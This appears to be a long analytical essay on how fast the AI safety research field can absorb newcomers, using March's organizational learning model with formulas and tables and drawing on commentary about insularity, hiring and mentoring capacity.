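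In memos for a private meeting in February 2026, leaders of organizations that work on existential risk broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than money. One thought recruiting experienced people who could lead organizations was far more important than recruiting beginners, and wrote that most fellowships acted as "internship programmes for the labs". The meeting is a poor guide to opinion in the wider field because, as one critic noted, the organizers had chosen guests partly for sharing a set of ideas and had given them memos promoting some of those ideas.

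AI safety organizations can be short of talent even when they have many applicants. One organization received 670 applications for one post, while others leave jobs unfilled for months because they can't find anyone they trust to do them well. A larger intake would increase the number of applicants immediately, but it would take several years to produce more experienced people, and only if someone trained the newcomers in the meantime.

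### The complaint that the field is closed

Other critics think the field listens too little to outsiders. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in *Transformer* in late 2025, the journalist Celia Ford described researchers and funders who live and work in the same few buildings and often date one another. She thought this created "an intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". *Transformer*, an online publication about AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which is also the field's main funder.

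Ford's complaint is partly about outside review. Many AI safety researchers publish on their own forums or as preprints because journals and conferences are slow. The head of one research organization told her that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. She reports that specialists in language processing have complained that newcomers to one popular branch of AI safety, the study of what goes on inside a model, tended to rediscover existing methods. An independent researcher who was hiring for his new team told her that taking on somebody he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger.

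Some readers who replied to the article on Transformer called the criticism out of date. One wrote that programs had once recruited mainly among effective altruists and their friends but now looked outside that circle, citing BlueDot's advertising on LinkedIn. Another said that most MATS scholars do publish at a major conference. Others agreed with Ford. One of them, who runs an AI safety program, thought the field spent too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions.

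Recruiting more widely addresses only part of the complaint. A lawyer who finds BlueDot through an advertisement brings experience that the field lacks, but she takes the same course as everyone else. Whether her experience changes anything depends on what happens when she disagrees with the course.

Some testimony suggests that disagreeing can be unpleasant. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the field had traditionally excluded the public by design. In a comment published by Transformer, a reader who described joining AI safety organizations as an outsider wrote that people who don't share the expectation of doom are "made to feel crazy or ostracized".

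Hiring may have a similar effect. Interviewers spoke with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Five of the seven described questions about applicants' values that favored people who had attended the community's events, taken part in its programs and learned its vocabulary. The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article about problems with hiring, which probably attracted people with complaints.

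If the field is closed, its members may also be wrong about something without noticing. Eric Drexler, a longtime writer on the future of technology, thinks the field has adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma", meaning the unexamined assumption that every sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal, with an animal's drive to survive. Evolution selected for that drive in animals, but AI systems have no such history. He may be wrong, and other researchers have arguments for expecting such drives that don't depend on evolution. But such a mistake would be hard to correct if every introductory course taught it.

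Interviews also suggest that the field is less uniform than its critics suppose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong aims. But the interviewer met more opposition to this view than expected, and concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each view is. The interviewees were also experts rather than beginners, so the opposition may have come from people secure enough to disagree.

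### What nobody has measured

None of this evidence shows how quickly newcomers adopt the field's views, and the closest substitute is an occasional anecdote. Someone who spent the summer of 2026 in a residency at Constellation's offices wrote that it had changed whom they talked to and which career choices seemed reasonable. A colleague had told them he was bothered by how much he had picked up the gestures and speech rhythms of the people around him. But mannerisms may spread faster than opinions about AI, and people who were unaffected would have had less reason to write about it.

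No one has measured how often newcomers change the views of established researchers. Young researchers have founded organizations and written influential papers, but neither shows that they changed those views, because a new organization can carry on an old agenda and a paper can be influential because it supports what its readers already believed.

Some of the material for a study probably exists. MATS has applicants answer questions about AI safety, and in 2023 it also asked scholars for a research plan a month into the program. Someone could remove the names and dates from both documents and have independent readers judge how close each scholar's views were to the mentor's at each point. Asking the mentors the same questions before and after each cohort would show whether their views had changed too. If scholars' views moved much closer to their mentors' within a month and the mentors'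 views hardly changed, that would suggest fast socialization and a code that changes slowly.

People also come to agree when one of them has the better argument, so such a study would have to distinguish scholars who learned by testing a mentor's view before adopting it from those who adopted it to fit in. The readers would have to look at scholars' reasons as well as their conclusions, and check whether each scholar could state the best objection to the view she had adopted.

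## What the model implies for absorbing newcomers in AI safety

March's model can show how recruitment, departures and teaching combine, and so which of them is likely to be the problem in AI safety. It can't give the number of people the field should take in each year, because nobody knows how quickly the field teaches its newcomers.

### Growth and turnover together

The following formula, which is not March's, combines growth with turnover. One period is now a year, and the code again stays fixed. During the year, a member who differs from the code on a question adopts its answer with probability p1, and every member leaves with probability e. At the end of the year, recruits replace everyone who left and also enlarge the group by a fraction g. If s is the unsocialized share, then:

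next year's s = ((1 - p1)(1 - e) × s + g + e) / (1 + g)

The share settles at:

s = (g + e) / (g + e + p1 - e × p1)

This formula reduces to the earlier turnover formula when there is no growth and to the growth formula when no one leaves. The table shows the share when 10 percent of members leave each year.

| Growth per year | p1 = 0.1 | p1 = 0.5 | p1 = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 18% | 11% |
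| 25% | 80% | 44% | 30% |
| 50% | 87% | 57% | 43% |
| 100% | 92% | 71% | 58% |

AI safety has probably been growing by 25 to 50 percent a year, but the departure rate and the three teaching speeds are invented. The figures also describe the group on the day after recruits arrive. At 25 percent growth, new recruits make up 28 percent of the group and still have all their differences. If p1 is 0.5, a year of teaching halves the average share of differences remaining across the group from 44 to 22 percent before the next intake. A field that takes people in all year round would be between those two levels.

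In March's runs, turnover helped the code when newcomers' share was about 11 percent and harmed it at 53 percent, though the harm depended partly on stopping after 20 periods. A share of 44 percent therefore doesn't prove that a group is growing too fast. But such a group has plenty of disagreement and is likely to gain more from faster teaching, as Rodan found with high turnover. This assumes that recruits differ from the code as much as March's did.

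### The blackjack argument

People in and around AI safety have argued about growth in similar terms. Habryka (2022), in *On funding, trust relationships, and scaling our community [PalmCone memo]*, compared the effective altruism community to a start-up that has found a product people want. The founders of such a company build up trust in one another while it is small, then use up that trust as it grows. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote the memo for a private conference of people working on AI alignment and community building. He feared that newcomers would arrive "far beyond our ability to culturally onboard them", and tentatively thought rapid expansion was not worth it.

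James Lucassen replied the same day with a rough model. In it, newcomers pick up knowledge and habits from the community as long as they have less of them than its average member. They learn faster when the gap is wide and when existing members greatly outnumber them. Lucassen compared growing a community to blackjack, where players try to get as close to 21 as they can but lose at once if they go over. A community wants to grow as fast as possible, since growing too slowly does gradual harm. But if it outgrows its ability to teach, the result is catastrophic because its average falls and probably never recovers.

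A commenter, Ardenlk, asked why lower average ability would make the community fail. Success seemed to Ardenlk to depend more on total ability, and adding a beginner raises the total even though it lowers the average. Ardenlk granted that beginners have some drawbacks, but said that showing these outweigh the benefits takes a further argument.

Lucassen accepted that the experienced members would remain, but he thought trust, discussion and reputation would disappear. The people using the community's name would become so different from the old core that further recruitment would only enlarge the new group. The old core would then do best to start again under another name.

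### Whether growth has a limit

If the socialization rate stays constant, a group's unsocialized share rises smoothly with its growth rate but never reaches 100 percent, so no growth rate makes the group collapse.

A constant rate is implausible when teaching needs experienced people, and AI safety seems to be short of them. MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, reports that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls. So suppose that newcomers learn only from members who already hold the code's beliefs. Let f be the socialization rate when nearly everyone is such a member. As newcomers make up more of the group, the rate falls:

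p1 = f × (1 - s)

If nobody leaves, the share then settles at:

s = g / f

At f = 0.5, growth of 25 percent a year leaves 50 percent of the group unsocialized, and growth of 40 percent leaves 80 percent. Once growth reaches 50 percent, the old culture's share of the group shrinks towards zero, because each experienced member can pass on the code to the equivalent of at most half a newcomer a year, so the experienced part of the group can't grow by more than 50 percent a year.

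Departures lower the limit because some of the teaching goes to people who replace those who have left. If 10 percent of members leave at random each year, the limit in this example falls from 50 to 35 percent. The probable range for AI safety's growth includes 35 percent, but this doesn't show whether the field has passed its own limit, because nobody knows f.

So Lucassen is right that a limit on teaching implies a limit on growth, but passing that limit is much less like going bust than the comparison suggests. The next table shows a group that starts with 1,000 experienced members and loses none of them. It counts each partly taught member as a fraction of a fully taught one, so two people who have each learned half of the code count as one.

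| Growth per year | Members after five years | Fully taught, constant p1 of 0.5 | Fully taught, limited mentoring with f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3,050 | 2,040 (67%) | 1,780 (58%) |
| 50% | 7,590 | 3,810 (50%) | 2,450 (32%) |
| 100% | 32,000 | 10,690 (33%) | 3,340 (10%) |

The group that doubles every year is far past its limit, and after five years only a tenth of the code's influence on its members remains. Yet it does better on Ardenlk's measure, the total number of fully taught members. It has almost twice as many as the group that grows by 25 percent, because with more newcomers to teach, its experienced members use more of their teaching capacity.

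The decline can also be reversed. If the doubling group stopped recruiting after five years and nobody left, more than half of its members' beliefs would match the code again within another five years. Even under Lucassen's rule, in which newcomers learn only up to the average, the average would recover, since each newcomer who improves raises it for the rest.

A permanent collapse requires experienced members to leave or to change. Luise, another commenter, suggested that newcomers with other motives would do limited harm as long as the community's leaders and grantmakers kept their own motives. Habryka responded by describing how experienced members can change. He had seen people who cared about honesty join groups that valued it less and soon adopt those groups' norms. He had also seen people on low salaries start to mind the low pay once less committed colleagues were earning more.

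Carroll and Harrison likewise let every member influence every other in their model of organizational culture. If experienced members pick up newcomers' habits at a rate d, under the same conditions as newcomers pick up theirs, the newcomers' share settles at g / (f - d). With f = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the limit on growth drops to 30 percent. If d is greater than f, the number of experienced members shrinks, and keeps shrinking even after recruitment stops. But Habryka's examples concern pay and honesty, and technical beliefs may not spread in the same way.

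The teaching model also leaves out the research time that mentors lose. The doubling group's larger total would be worth less if its experienced members did nothing but teach.

If there is no collapse, Lucassen and Ardenlk disagree mainly about whether the share of experienced members matters more than their number. The answer depends on how ideas spread. *The Median Researcher Problem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, claims that researchers of roughly average ability determine which ideas spread in a field because they do most of the spreading. If most researchers in a field misunderstand statistics, badly analyzed results will circulate even though the best researchers can see the flaws. On this view, a fall in the share of experienced members is a serious loss, however many of them there are.

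Commenters replied that a few people have most of the influence in a field, and that the heads of laboratories matter more than the median researcher. One pointed out that ordinary engineers copy the best ones because anyone can see whose machines work. Another remembered a researcher who knew the field's methods were shaky but saw no way to change them, so raising average understanding might not have helped.

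AI safety includes both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. Anyone can see whether an attack gets past a particular safeguard, so good research on safeguards may spread regardless of how much the average reader knows. Nobody can yet tell whether a plan for controlling much more capable systems would succeed, so the spread of good research on such plans probably depends more on the average reader's judgment. If so, fast growth is a greater risk to the research that is hardest to check.

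Lucassen's model, like Harrison and Carroll's, measures how much of the existing culture people have absorbed, not whether its beliefs are true. Diluting a false belief does no harm, and a field that loses half of its old culture also loses half of its errors, although its members can't tell which beliefs were wrong.

### Where AI safety departs from the model

Recruits to AI safety do not hold a random sample of opinions. Employers told MATS Research that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong endorsement from a colleague with an established reputation. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* thought that people doing the hiring often had little expertise in it and were unsure what a good candidate looked like, so they avoided risk and favored people they already knew.

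If recruits arrive with only a fifth of the differences that random newcomers would have, the formula's unsocialized share is also a fifth as large. In the example with 25 percent growth, it falls from 44 to 9 percent. Choosing recruits for agreement therefore makes fast growth safer for the code but less useful for correcting it. One also can't judge from the number of newcomers how much fresh opinion the field is getting.

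Departures from the field are not random either, since people who can't find a post after a fellowship presumably leave more often than established researchers do. This pattern protects the field's ability to teach. If only people who have not yet learned the code leave, the growth limit in the earlier example rises from 35 back to 50 percent. But the field also loses those people's disagreements, probably before anyone has learned from them. If experienced people leave instead, perhaps because supervising has worn them out, the field can absorb fewer newcomers than the formula predicts.

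March's organization has one code, while AI safety has several. Its companies, universities and policy institutes disagree about the main dangers, so a newcomer who quickly adopts one group's views may still disagree with another's. Fast teaching inside each group therefore destroys less variety than it would in March's organization, and the field can tolerate more of it. This advantage shrinks if every group's recruits have taken the same courses, or if the same few people decide which groups get money. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, puts the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at a few dozen.

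The most damaging difference is that nobody can reliably identify the superior group. Organizations told MATS Research that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish researchers who could work independently from those who did well only under close supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. Both findings concern competence, which should be easier to judge than who is right about a danger that has not yet arisen.

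Employers would like mentors to give every departing fellow a structured evaluation, covering qualities such as research taste and independence. This would help employers compare candidates, but a mentor is likely to see good taste in a fellow who picks the problems the mentor would have picked. Some employers also suggested four-week work trials, which could screen four or five times as many people. These would presumably favor people who adapt to an organization quickly over March's slow learners. If the field can't recognize better-informed newcomers, growth will still add workers but will correct few of the field's mistakes.

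In another respect, March's rules make newcomers look less useful than they can be in research, because the organization's code changes only in response to members whose beliefs are more accurate overall. A newcomer has almost no chance of being more accurate than a code that is right about 27 facts out of 30, but she has a 70 percent chance of being right about at least one of the three it has wrong. If her colleagues could test a single claim regardless of how much else she knew, most newcomers could correct an error on their first day.

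It would be hard to tell which of a recruit's disagreements with the code are correct. On average she contradicts it on ten questions and is right about one. Ten tests are worth running to remove an error from what everybody believes if each takes an afternoon, but nobody will run them if each takes a year. Teaching doesn't improve these odds, because it removes her right and wrong disagreements at the same rate. A recruit who has worked for years in another discipline should do better than one in ten on questions close to that discipline, so employers could test those first.

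The subject of AI safety is also changing fast. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that automation had "completely changed" how they worked within three years. In the simulations, changing facts make newcomers more valuable and seniority a worse guide to who is right. But the same interviews suggest that some of what experienced people know is still valuable. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. So rapid change strengthens the case for newcomers who question the field's plans more than it strengthens the case for newcomers who carry them out.

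### Choosing between more people, faster teaching and different recruits

Admitting more people makes sense where experienced members have time to teach them and the applicants just below the cutoff are about as good as those just above it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, that the larger ones have very little time to read each application, and that many admit fewer people than they have room for. Good candidates are probably rejected by chance. But programs may also leave places empty because they think the remaining applicants are not good enough, and nobody has checked whether they are right.

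A program could test whether to expand by filling a few places by lottery from the applicants it found hardest to decide about, then comparing what the winners and losers were doing two years later. If the winners did useful work and most of the losers left for other careers, the program should expand. If the losers entered the field anyway and did just as well, more places would achieve little.

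Most technical organizations in the MATS Research interviews instead had too few supervisors, so admitting more newcomers would slow everyone's learning. Some larger organizations clearly had the capacity but could not get approval to hire. An organization that lacks supervisors gains more by teaching faster, or by getting more teaching out of each experienced person's time. It could hire research managers, who according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* don't need to be great researchers, though they are particularly hard to find. It could also let newcomers practice on a large shared codebase, or place future policy staff in a government office, where they would learn things that few people have written down.

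In the model, any of these measures would raise f, and therefore the rate of growth the field can sustain. A program could test whether mentoring limits growth by randomly giving some mentors two fellows and others four. If the socialization rate is constant, fellows in both groups should learn equally fast, but if mentoring is the limit, those who share a mentor with three others should take longer to start working independently. The test should also record how much of their own research the mentors finish.

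March's warning about fast teaching matters most for questions on which the teachers may be wrong. His model uses one socialization rate for every question, but a real program doesn't have to. It can teach programming, experimental technique and how government works quickly, since mistakes in these soon become obvious, and give newcomers longer to decide which dangers are most serious. But newcomers also need some opportunity to challenge settled beliefs, since Rodan's restricted experiments failed because they left such beliefs alone.

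If recruits arrive with different views and give them up within months without seeing much evidence, the field should protect their dissent. The easiest way is to ask for it early. A program could have newcomers write down where they think the field is mistaken before their first seminar, and then test a few of the claims that are simplest to check. Someone other than the mentor could evaluate fellows who disagree with the mentor. Only some newcomers need this protection, since March's mixed organizations did well with some slow learners among many fast ones. A few grants that let people pursue their own questions for a year or two might be enough.

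Protecting dissent achieves nothing if recruits already agree with the field when they arrive. If applicants' answers on disputed questions nearly match those of established researchers, slower teaching would only leave people less skilled for longer, and a bigger intake from the same sources would add workers but few new ideas. The field would then have to recruit outside its usual sources, for example among experienced people in other disciplines who have never taken its courses.

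Such people need more introduction to the field, so they compete with other newcomers for mentors' time. Employers don't seem eager to hire them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organizations filling senior operations jobs want experience and commitment to the mission, but mostly find committed beginners or experienced people who lack that commitment. In technical research, MATS Research found that demand was strongest for people who could quickly run experiments on established agendas. Yet most of the technical organizations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the routine work. A program that selects only for today's vacancies may train people for jobs that will soon be scarcer.

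How much this matters depends on how often newcomers are right when they disagree with the field. Researchers could measure that with questions that will be answered within a year or so, such as whether a planned experiment will work or a safeguard will hold up against the next generation of models. Newcomers and established researchers would both answer before the newcomers' training and again after it. If the newcomers' original disagreements turned out to be right about one time in twenty, the field would lose little by teaching them quickly. If they were right four times in ten, and most of the newcomers had changed their minds by the second round, the training would be removing knowledge the field needs. These questions are not typical of everything the field studies, so a good result for established researchers would support teaching their technical judgment quickly, but not necessarily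 their views about distant risks.
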